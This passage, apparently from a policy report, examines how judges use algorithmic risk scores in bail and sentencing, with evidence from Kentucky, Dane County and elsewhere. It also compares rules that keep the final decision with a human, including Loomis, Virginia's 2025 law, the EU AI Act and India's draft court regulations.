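The judge compares the expected loss to his or her own reputation from each decision. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, which would lose the judge 10 units of reputation, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if he has to pay bail, which would lose the judge 3. The expected loss is 2 units from release and 1.5 from money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation of release lets the judge share the blame and reduces the loss from misconduct to 6 units, the expected loss from release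 falls to 1.2, and the judge releases the defendant even though his risk of misconduct hasn't changed.

The data fit this account but don't measure what judges feared. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the state legislature and they thought they should respect it. Following it may also have saved them a little effort, since they had to give a reason to override it, though a few words to a court officer on the telephone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

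Albright supports the explanation with anecdotes. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. After a killing that followed his office's low bail recommendation, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. Such blame comes from politicians and the press, so Albright's account could be right even though survey participants did not blame a judge less for following an algorithm.

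Even with this effect, Kentucky's judges often overrode the recommendations. Before the law, 32% of all defendants received lenient bail, while the new recommendation for leniency covered about 90% of cases. If lenient decisions rose by half, to about 48% of cases, judges were still overriding about half of the recommendations.

### Judges use scores when someone is watching

If judges follow algorithms partly for protection, they should do so more when they feel exposed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, using judges who had to win competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, which suggests that the judges were protecting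 their careers, not using the tool better.

This fits the prediction that judges follow harsh advice more readily than lenient advice because they fear blame. The Kentucky evidence shows that judges can follow lenient advice too, at least when a legislature supports it.

The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed judges in four courts and found that they invoked risk scores selectively, in response to public scrutiny. A judge who cites a score as the reason for a decision may have reached that decision without it, which interviews can reveal but court records cannot. An observer would count such a case as one in which the judge followed the algorithm. But judges may not know their own motives or may prefer not to admit them, and interviews in four courts cannot show how common the practice is.

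Other judges largely ignore the tool, as Dasha Pruss found in a 2023 study. Albright cites this study among ethnographic work that found a "decoupling" between how people expect courts to use algorithms and how courts actually use them. A judge who ignores the score cannot defer to it blindly, but does not check it either, so the defendant gets a decision that is no better informed than it would be without the tool.

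### How much do judges check?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk assessment tools have had at most a very modest effect on judges' decisions, and that the available evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of algorithmic advice on judges' sentencing declined over time. The reviewers stress that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them American. They also discuss a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found fewer people behind bars where courts used such tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

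Laboratory experiments also suggest that people seldom change their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. In the 2019 bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants did so in only 7% of cases. The two randomized trials found a similar shift of about 6 points, but they measured a net change in agreement, and the participants in the bail experiment were not judges. In another experiment, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants who saw the algorithm's advice predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone.

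Kentucky is the exception to these small effects. A state law there applied the recommendation to most defendants at once, whereas the trials showed judges the advice in about half of the cases. Raji and Liu's argument about consistency could explain the larger response in Kentucky, but so could the legislature's authority.

Judges who rely little on an algorithm may still give the case little attention. The best evidence on attention comes from researchers' descriptions of court routines. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided before the hearing, based on a report by pretrial staff. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, the defendant appeared by video from jail, and the judge typically asked no questions. In Kentucky, a court officer described the case by telephone and the judge decided within a few minutes. In Utah, judges made the first decision without a live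 hearing. They logged in to a website and read the charges, the arresting officer's account, which was usually a paragraph or two, and any criminal record they chose to look up.

Such a review may satisfy survey participants, who rated a judge's brief look at a case as just as fair as a thorough one, but it would be of little use to Weller. In Utah, neither he nor his lawyer could have shown the judge the hospital letter at that first decision. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judge would probably have decided before anyone mentioned it. In Dane County, his lawyer could have raised it at the hearing, and the judge could have weighed it against the score.

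## Laws and court rules that keep the final decision with a human

The judges in Kentucky, Utah and the mid-Atlantic city could all reject the algorithm's advice, however little time they spent on a case. Most laws on AI in criminal courts protect that power, but few make sure that judges use it. How much such a law would help Weller depends on whether it only requires a judge to sign the order, lets the judge override the score, or makes the judge give reasons beyond the score.

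### Loomis requires reasons besides the score

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which concerns sentencing, not bail. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him high on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment.

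Loomis argued that using the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He said that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept the weights secret, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that he could at least check the 21 questions and answers in his COMPAS report, about matters such as his earlier arrests.

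But the court barred judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must warn judges that the weights are secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about racial bias.

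The duty to explain requires a judge to do more than sign the decision, but it is easy to meet. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites a defendant's record may be repeating the facts that produced the score. If the same rule applied to Weller, the judge could write that he had missed a hearing and had lived in the county for only four months, both of which had already helped raise his score to 7.

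The court also accepted the trial judge's later statement that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. Judges cannot easily tell how much advice has influenced their own decisions. In Dane County, researchers needed a randomized trial to measure how much algorithmic advice changed one judge's decisions.

Loomis challenged only the use of scores at sentencing, and the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. The court said risk tools are poorly suited to setting the length of a sentence because sentences also serve aims such as retribution. That reasoning applies poorly to bail, since a bail decision is mostly a prediction. The court's concerns about the tool's secret weights and its reliance on group data apply to both sentencing and bail. A 2019 Idaho law addresses the secrecy by barring the makers of pretrial tools from claiming trade secrets and letting defendants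 see the calculations behind their own scores.

Kentucky's 2011 law required judges to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, which made following it the easier choice. Under *Loomis*, by contrast, a judge who follows the score has to find other grounds for the decision.

### Virginia requires a human to be involved

A newer Virginia law covers bail explicitly. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judicial officer or other person in charge to make every decision on pretrial detention or release. No such decision may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker", which rules out decisions by AI alone. Defendants may challenge the use of an AI recommendation on any ground the law already allows, but the section gives them no new right to reasons or to information about the tool.

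"Involvement" is a weak requirement, and legislators had first passed a stronger one. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025) barred decisions made "solely on the basis of" an AI tool's recommendation or prediction. The governor then proposed changes, and the final law lacks this ban. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025).

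Suppose Weller's judge reads only the score and then signs the order. Under the first version, Weller could have argued that the score was the sole basis for the order. Under the final law, he would have to argue that a judge who reads only the score has not really made the decision. A court might agree, but the law does not define what counts as making a decision.

The first version would not have helped him much more in practice, because a judge could get around the word "solely" by mentioning one other fact. The Virginia General Assembly's *Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, apparently an earlier draft, defined human oversight as a process in which a qualified person "reviews and approves" the tool's output. That would have required a review, though not a thorough one. The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on AI, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled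 with AI this session* (2025), but the law prevents only decisions in which no human takes part.

### European law requires a power to override, but not yet

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, AI systems that help judges interpret facts or apply the law count as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or override its output. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

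The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply to courts. An amending regulation postponed the obligations for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The EU AI Act's clearest statement against AI judges is that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity". This statement is not binding by itself because it appears in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting the law. One binding rule, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It is unclear how far this ban covers bail scores, which also draw on court records.

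The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 already applies to criminal justice authorities. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have adverse legal effects on a person. It allows an exception if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. On its own, the article would let a parliament authorise an AI judge as long as defendants could ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

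The European Convention on Human Rights makes it much harder to let a computer decide bail and involve a human only on appeal. Under Article 5, the police must promptly bring anyone they arrest on suspicion of a crime before a judge or another officer with judicial power. A right to appeal to a human against the computer's order would probably not meet that requirement.

### When the score counts as the decision

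All these rules assume that a decision can be distinguished from the advice before it. The EU's Court of Justice questioned that distinction in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

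The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had nobody to ask about the score, because the lender did not know how the agency calculated it and the agency could have denied deciding anything. Weller would face the same problem if his judge cited his score and Equivant kept the weights secret.

The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not govern how criminal authorities handle data about defendants. But Article 11 of the directive uses similar language, so a court could apply the same reasoning to it. A score that a judge relied on heavily would then count as an automated decision and need a law to authorise it, even if the judge signed the final decision.

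Such a court would have to determine how heavily the judge relied on the score. In the SCHUFA case, the German court that referred the questions had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. In bail cases, a high rate of agreement may not show reliance, because the Dane County judge would usually have agreed with the tool without seeing its advice. A judge who signs whatever order the court's software drafts comes much closer to relying on the software as the lenders relied on SCHUFA's score.

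### India's draft rules would keep scores away from judges

India may go further than Europe or the United States by banning the scores themselves. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) appeared as a draft for public comment in June 2026 and were still a draft on 24 November, when Jagran's Hindi-language report on AI in Indian courts (2026) described them. Even after adoption, the rules would take effect in each High Court's area only on a date set by that court's Chief Justice.

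The draft generally favours AI and encourages courts to use it for tasks such as translation, transcription and legal research. But it prohibits risk scoring "for any purpose in Court processes", and gives flight risk and eligibility for bail as examples. No authority could relax this ban, which would rule out both an AI judge and a human judge who sees a risk score.

It is unclear whether the definitions cover simple tools. The draft describes AI as a machine-based system that "infers, learns, and generates" predictions, but it also lists algorithms and software as examples. COMPAS might therefore count as AI even though its formula does not change from case to case. A clerk who adds up the PSA's points by hand is not using a machine, so the definition may not cover that.

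For AI tools that remain legal, the draft makes the officer who uses them solely accountable for the decision. The officer could not excuse a clearly wrong decision by pointing to the tool's output or opacity, so the tool would not be a liability shield in law. The rule could make a judge a moral crumple zone, blamed for an error that nobody in the courtroom could have noticed, although the draft also holds suppliers accountable for their systems' accuracy.

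On 28 November 2026, India's former Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud defended a similar ban. Jha reports in *Bail can't be based on probability scores* that he proposed five tests for AI in court, and that a tool failing any of them should not be used there. Judicial decisions must stay under human control, and no AI probability scores may be used where someone's liberty is at stake. Courts must also tell litigants when they use AI, reach people without digital access, and protect sensitive data.

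Under the ban on scores, judges would still have to make predictions. A judge who asks whether Weller will come back to court is estimating a probability from memories of other defendants, even without putting a number on it. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges made worse predictions than the tool when they overrode it, so a ban there could have led to more mistakes. In Dane County, where the advice brought no detectable improvement, a ban might have done little harm. People who think the state should never jail someone because of what similar people did may accept the extra mistakes, but they would also have to object to much of what human judges do.

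The table compares what the main rules require as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Must a human decide? | Power to override | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* (Wisconsin, sentencing) | In force | Yes | Yes, and the score may not be the determining factor | The judge must explain independent factors |
| Virginia's 2025 law | In force | Yes | Implied, because the judge makes the decision | Not required by this law |
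| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | Stated only in the recitals | Yes | Right to an explanation |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | In force | Yes, unless a law authorises automation | Human intervention, at least on request | Mentioned only in the recitals |
| India's draft rules | Not in force | Yes | Yes for permitted tools; bail scores banned | No general duty to give reasons for each decision |

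### Kentucky releases some defendants without a judge

No jurisdiction is known to let a score alone keep a defendant in jail until trial, but some defendants are released without a judge's decision. In many American counties, people can leave jail before they see a judge by paying a fixed amount listed for their charge. Kentucky has used a risk score to allow this kind of early release. By 2017, its supreme court had authorised the Administrative Release Program statewide. Court employees called pretrial officers could release people accused of certain nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours if their risk scores were low enough.

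An officer carried out the release, but the list of charges and the score largely determined who qualified. In that respect, the program worked like an AI judge. But it could only release a defendant or leave the case for a judge, while a full AI judge could also order detention. In Kentucky, Weller would have had to wait for a judge, because he would probably face a felony charge for stealing a car. He could then have tried to show the judge the hospital letter.

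Release-only automation can free someone who goes on to commit a crime, or make a harmless person wait a few hours for a judge, but it cannot jail that person until trial. Officials can also see its most serious mistakes, because court records show whether the people it released came back, and they can change the cut-off in response. If an AI judge detained people, many of its errors would be hard to detect because no one could observe whether those people would have returned to court.

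The objections to AI judges are also somewhat weaker when the program can release people but not detain them. A defendant who is released has little need for a hearing or an explanation, though a victim might want both. The *Robot Court* experiments did not test whether the public agrees.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

The law professor Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is no general right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds for such a right: humans decide more accurately, people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state owes each person a reasoned and individual decision, and machine decisions harm others. He finds that none justifies a general right, partly because human decisions often fall short of the same standards. For example, a judge's reasoning is also hidden, and a judge's written reasons may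 not be the real ones.

Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A tool is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match what happens. For example, about 30% of the defendants it rates at 30% risk should miss a hearing or commit a crime. This right would be hard to enforce for bail, because there is no record of what people who stayed in jail would have done if released. It might also do little for Weller. A tool can predict the overall rate correctly for 100 defendants with his score and still be wrong about him, since it cannot take the hospital letter into account.

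In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (2022), Winter also takes human judges as the standard of comparison, so AI need only be better than they are, not perfect. If it is better, a state might even be obliged to use it. Winter relies on the New York bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the algorithm reduced both crime and racial disparities. Using an algorithm also requires officials to choose openly between jailing fewer people and preventing more crime, a choice that individual judges otherwise make case by case without stating it.

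Defenders of human judges reply that a judgment needs more than accuracy to be legitimate. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that giving reasons is part of judicial power, and that a court may bind people only if a human judge has written a justification for the particular case and can defend it. In De Oliveira's view, a statistical tool cannot provide that justification, however accurate it is, because its output is a correlation. De Oliveira would therefore allow AI to support a decision as long as the decision's legal force still comes from reasoning written by a human.

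Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that those who judge others in a democracy should be liable to judgment themselves. A judge who jails Weller could one day be arrested and judged too, which could never happen to a program. This argument would apply even to an AI that gave excellent reasons.

Progress in AI could more easily weaken De Oliveira's argument. COMPAS gives no reasons, but in the experiment by Posner and Saran, a language model wrote coherent opinions about its case. The question is then whether reasons must come from someone who can be questioned about them and held responsible. If so, many human decisions also fail the test. A Kentucky judge who told a court officer "flight risk" over the telephone gave Weller's counterparts almost nothing to contest. The argument therefore supports a right to a reasoned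 decision at least as strongly as a right to a human one.

Winter is optimistic about the accuracy of AI judges but also worries that they may weaken judicial independence. Today, a government that wants more people in jail has to persuade or replace many judges. With an AI judge, whoever controls the cut-off could change the outcome of thousands of cases at once. A human judge with real power to override the AI would provide some protection, even if the judge's predictions were no better than the AI's.

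### Can judges do the checking that the rules assume?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others are meant to make the human's contribution meaningful. Green objects that they all depend on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which experiments suggest people do badly. People often reject good advice and follow bad advice, and explanations do not reliably help them tell the two apart.

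Green's second objection, similar to the worry about human-washing, is that oversight rules make flawed algorithms look acceptable. A legislature can approve a doubtful tool by promising that a judge will check it, and officials can then blame the judge if the tool fails. Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

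Evidence from bail courts partly supports this. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool, but a few did better, and the Dane County judge made fewer mistakes about violent crime than the tool would have. So a rule that lets judges override a score has different effects in different courts, which is a reason to test it locally, as Green proposes.

Another reply is that a human can serve purposes other than correcting errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several, including justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected and taking responsibility for the result. They urge lawmakers to state which purpose the human should serve, because each requires something different. For example, a judge needs time, information about the tool and access to facts it lacks in order to catch errors, but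 must at least hear Weller and explain the order in order to answer to him.

Green could respond that a judge who relied on a score without understanding it cannot honestly explain or answer for the result. This objection is strong against a rule like Virginia's, which requires only that a human be involved. It is weaker against a rule that requires judges to read the file and write down a provisional decision before they see the score. Judges would then have their own reasons to give, and the court would have a record of how often the score changed their minds.
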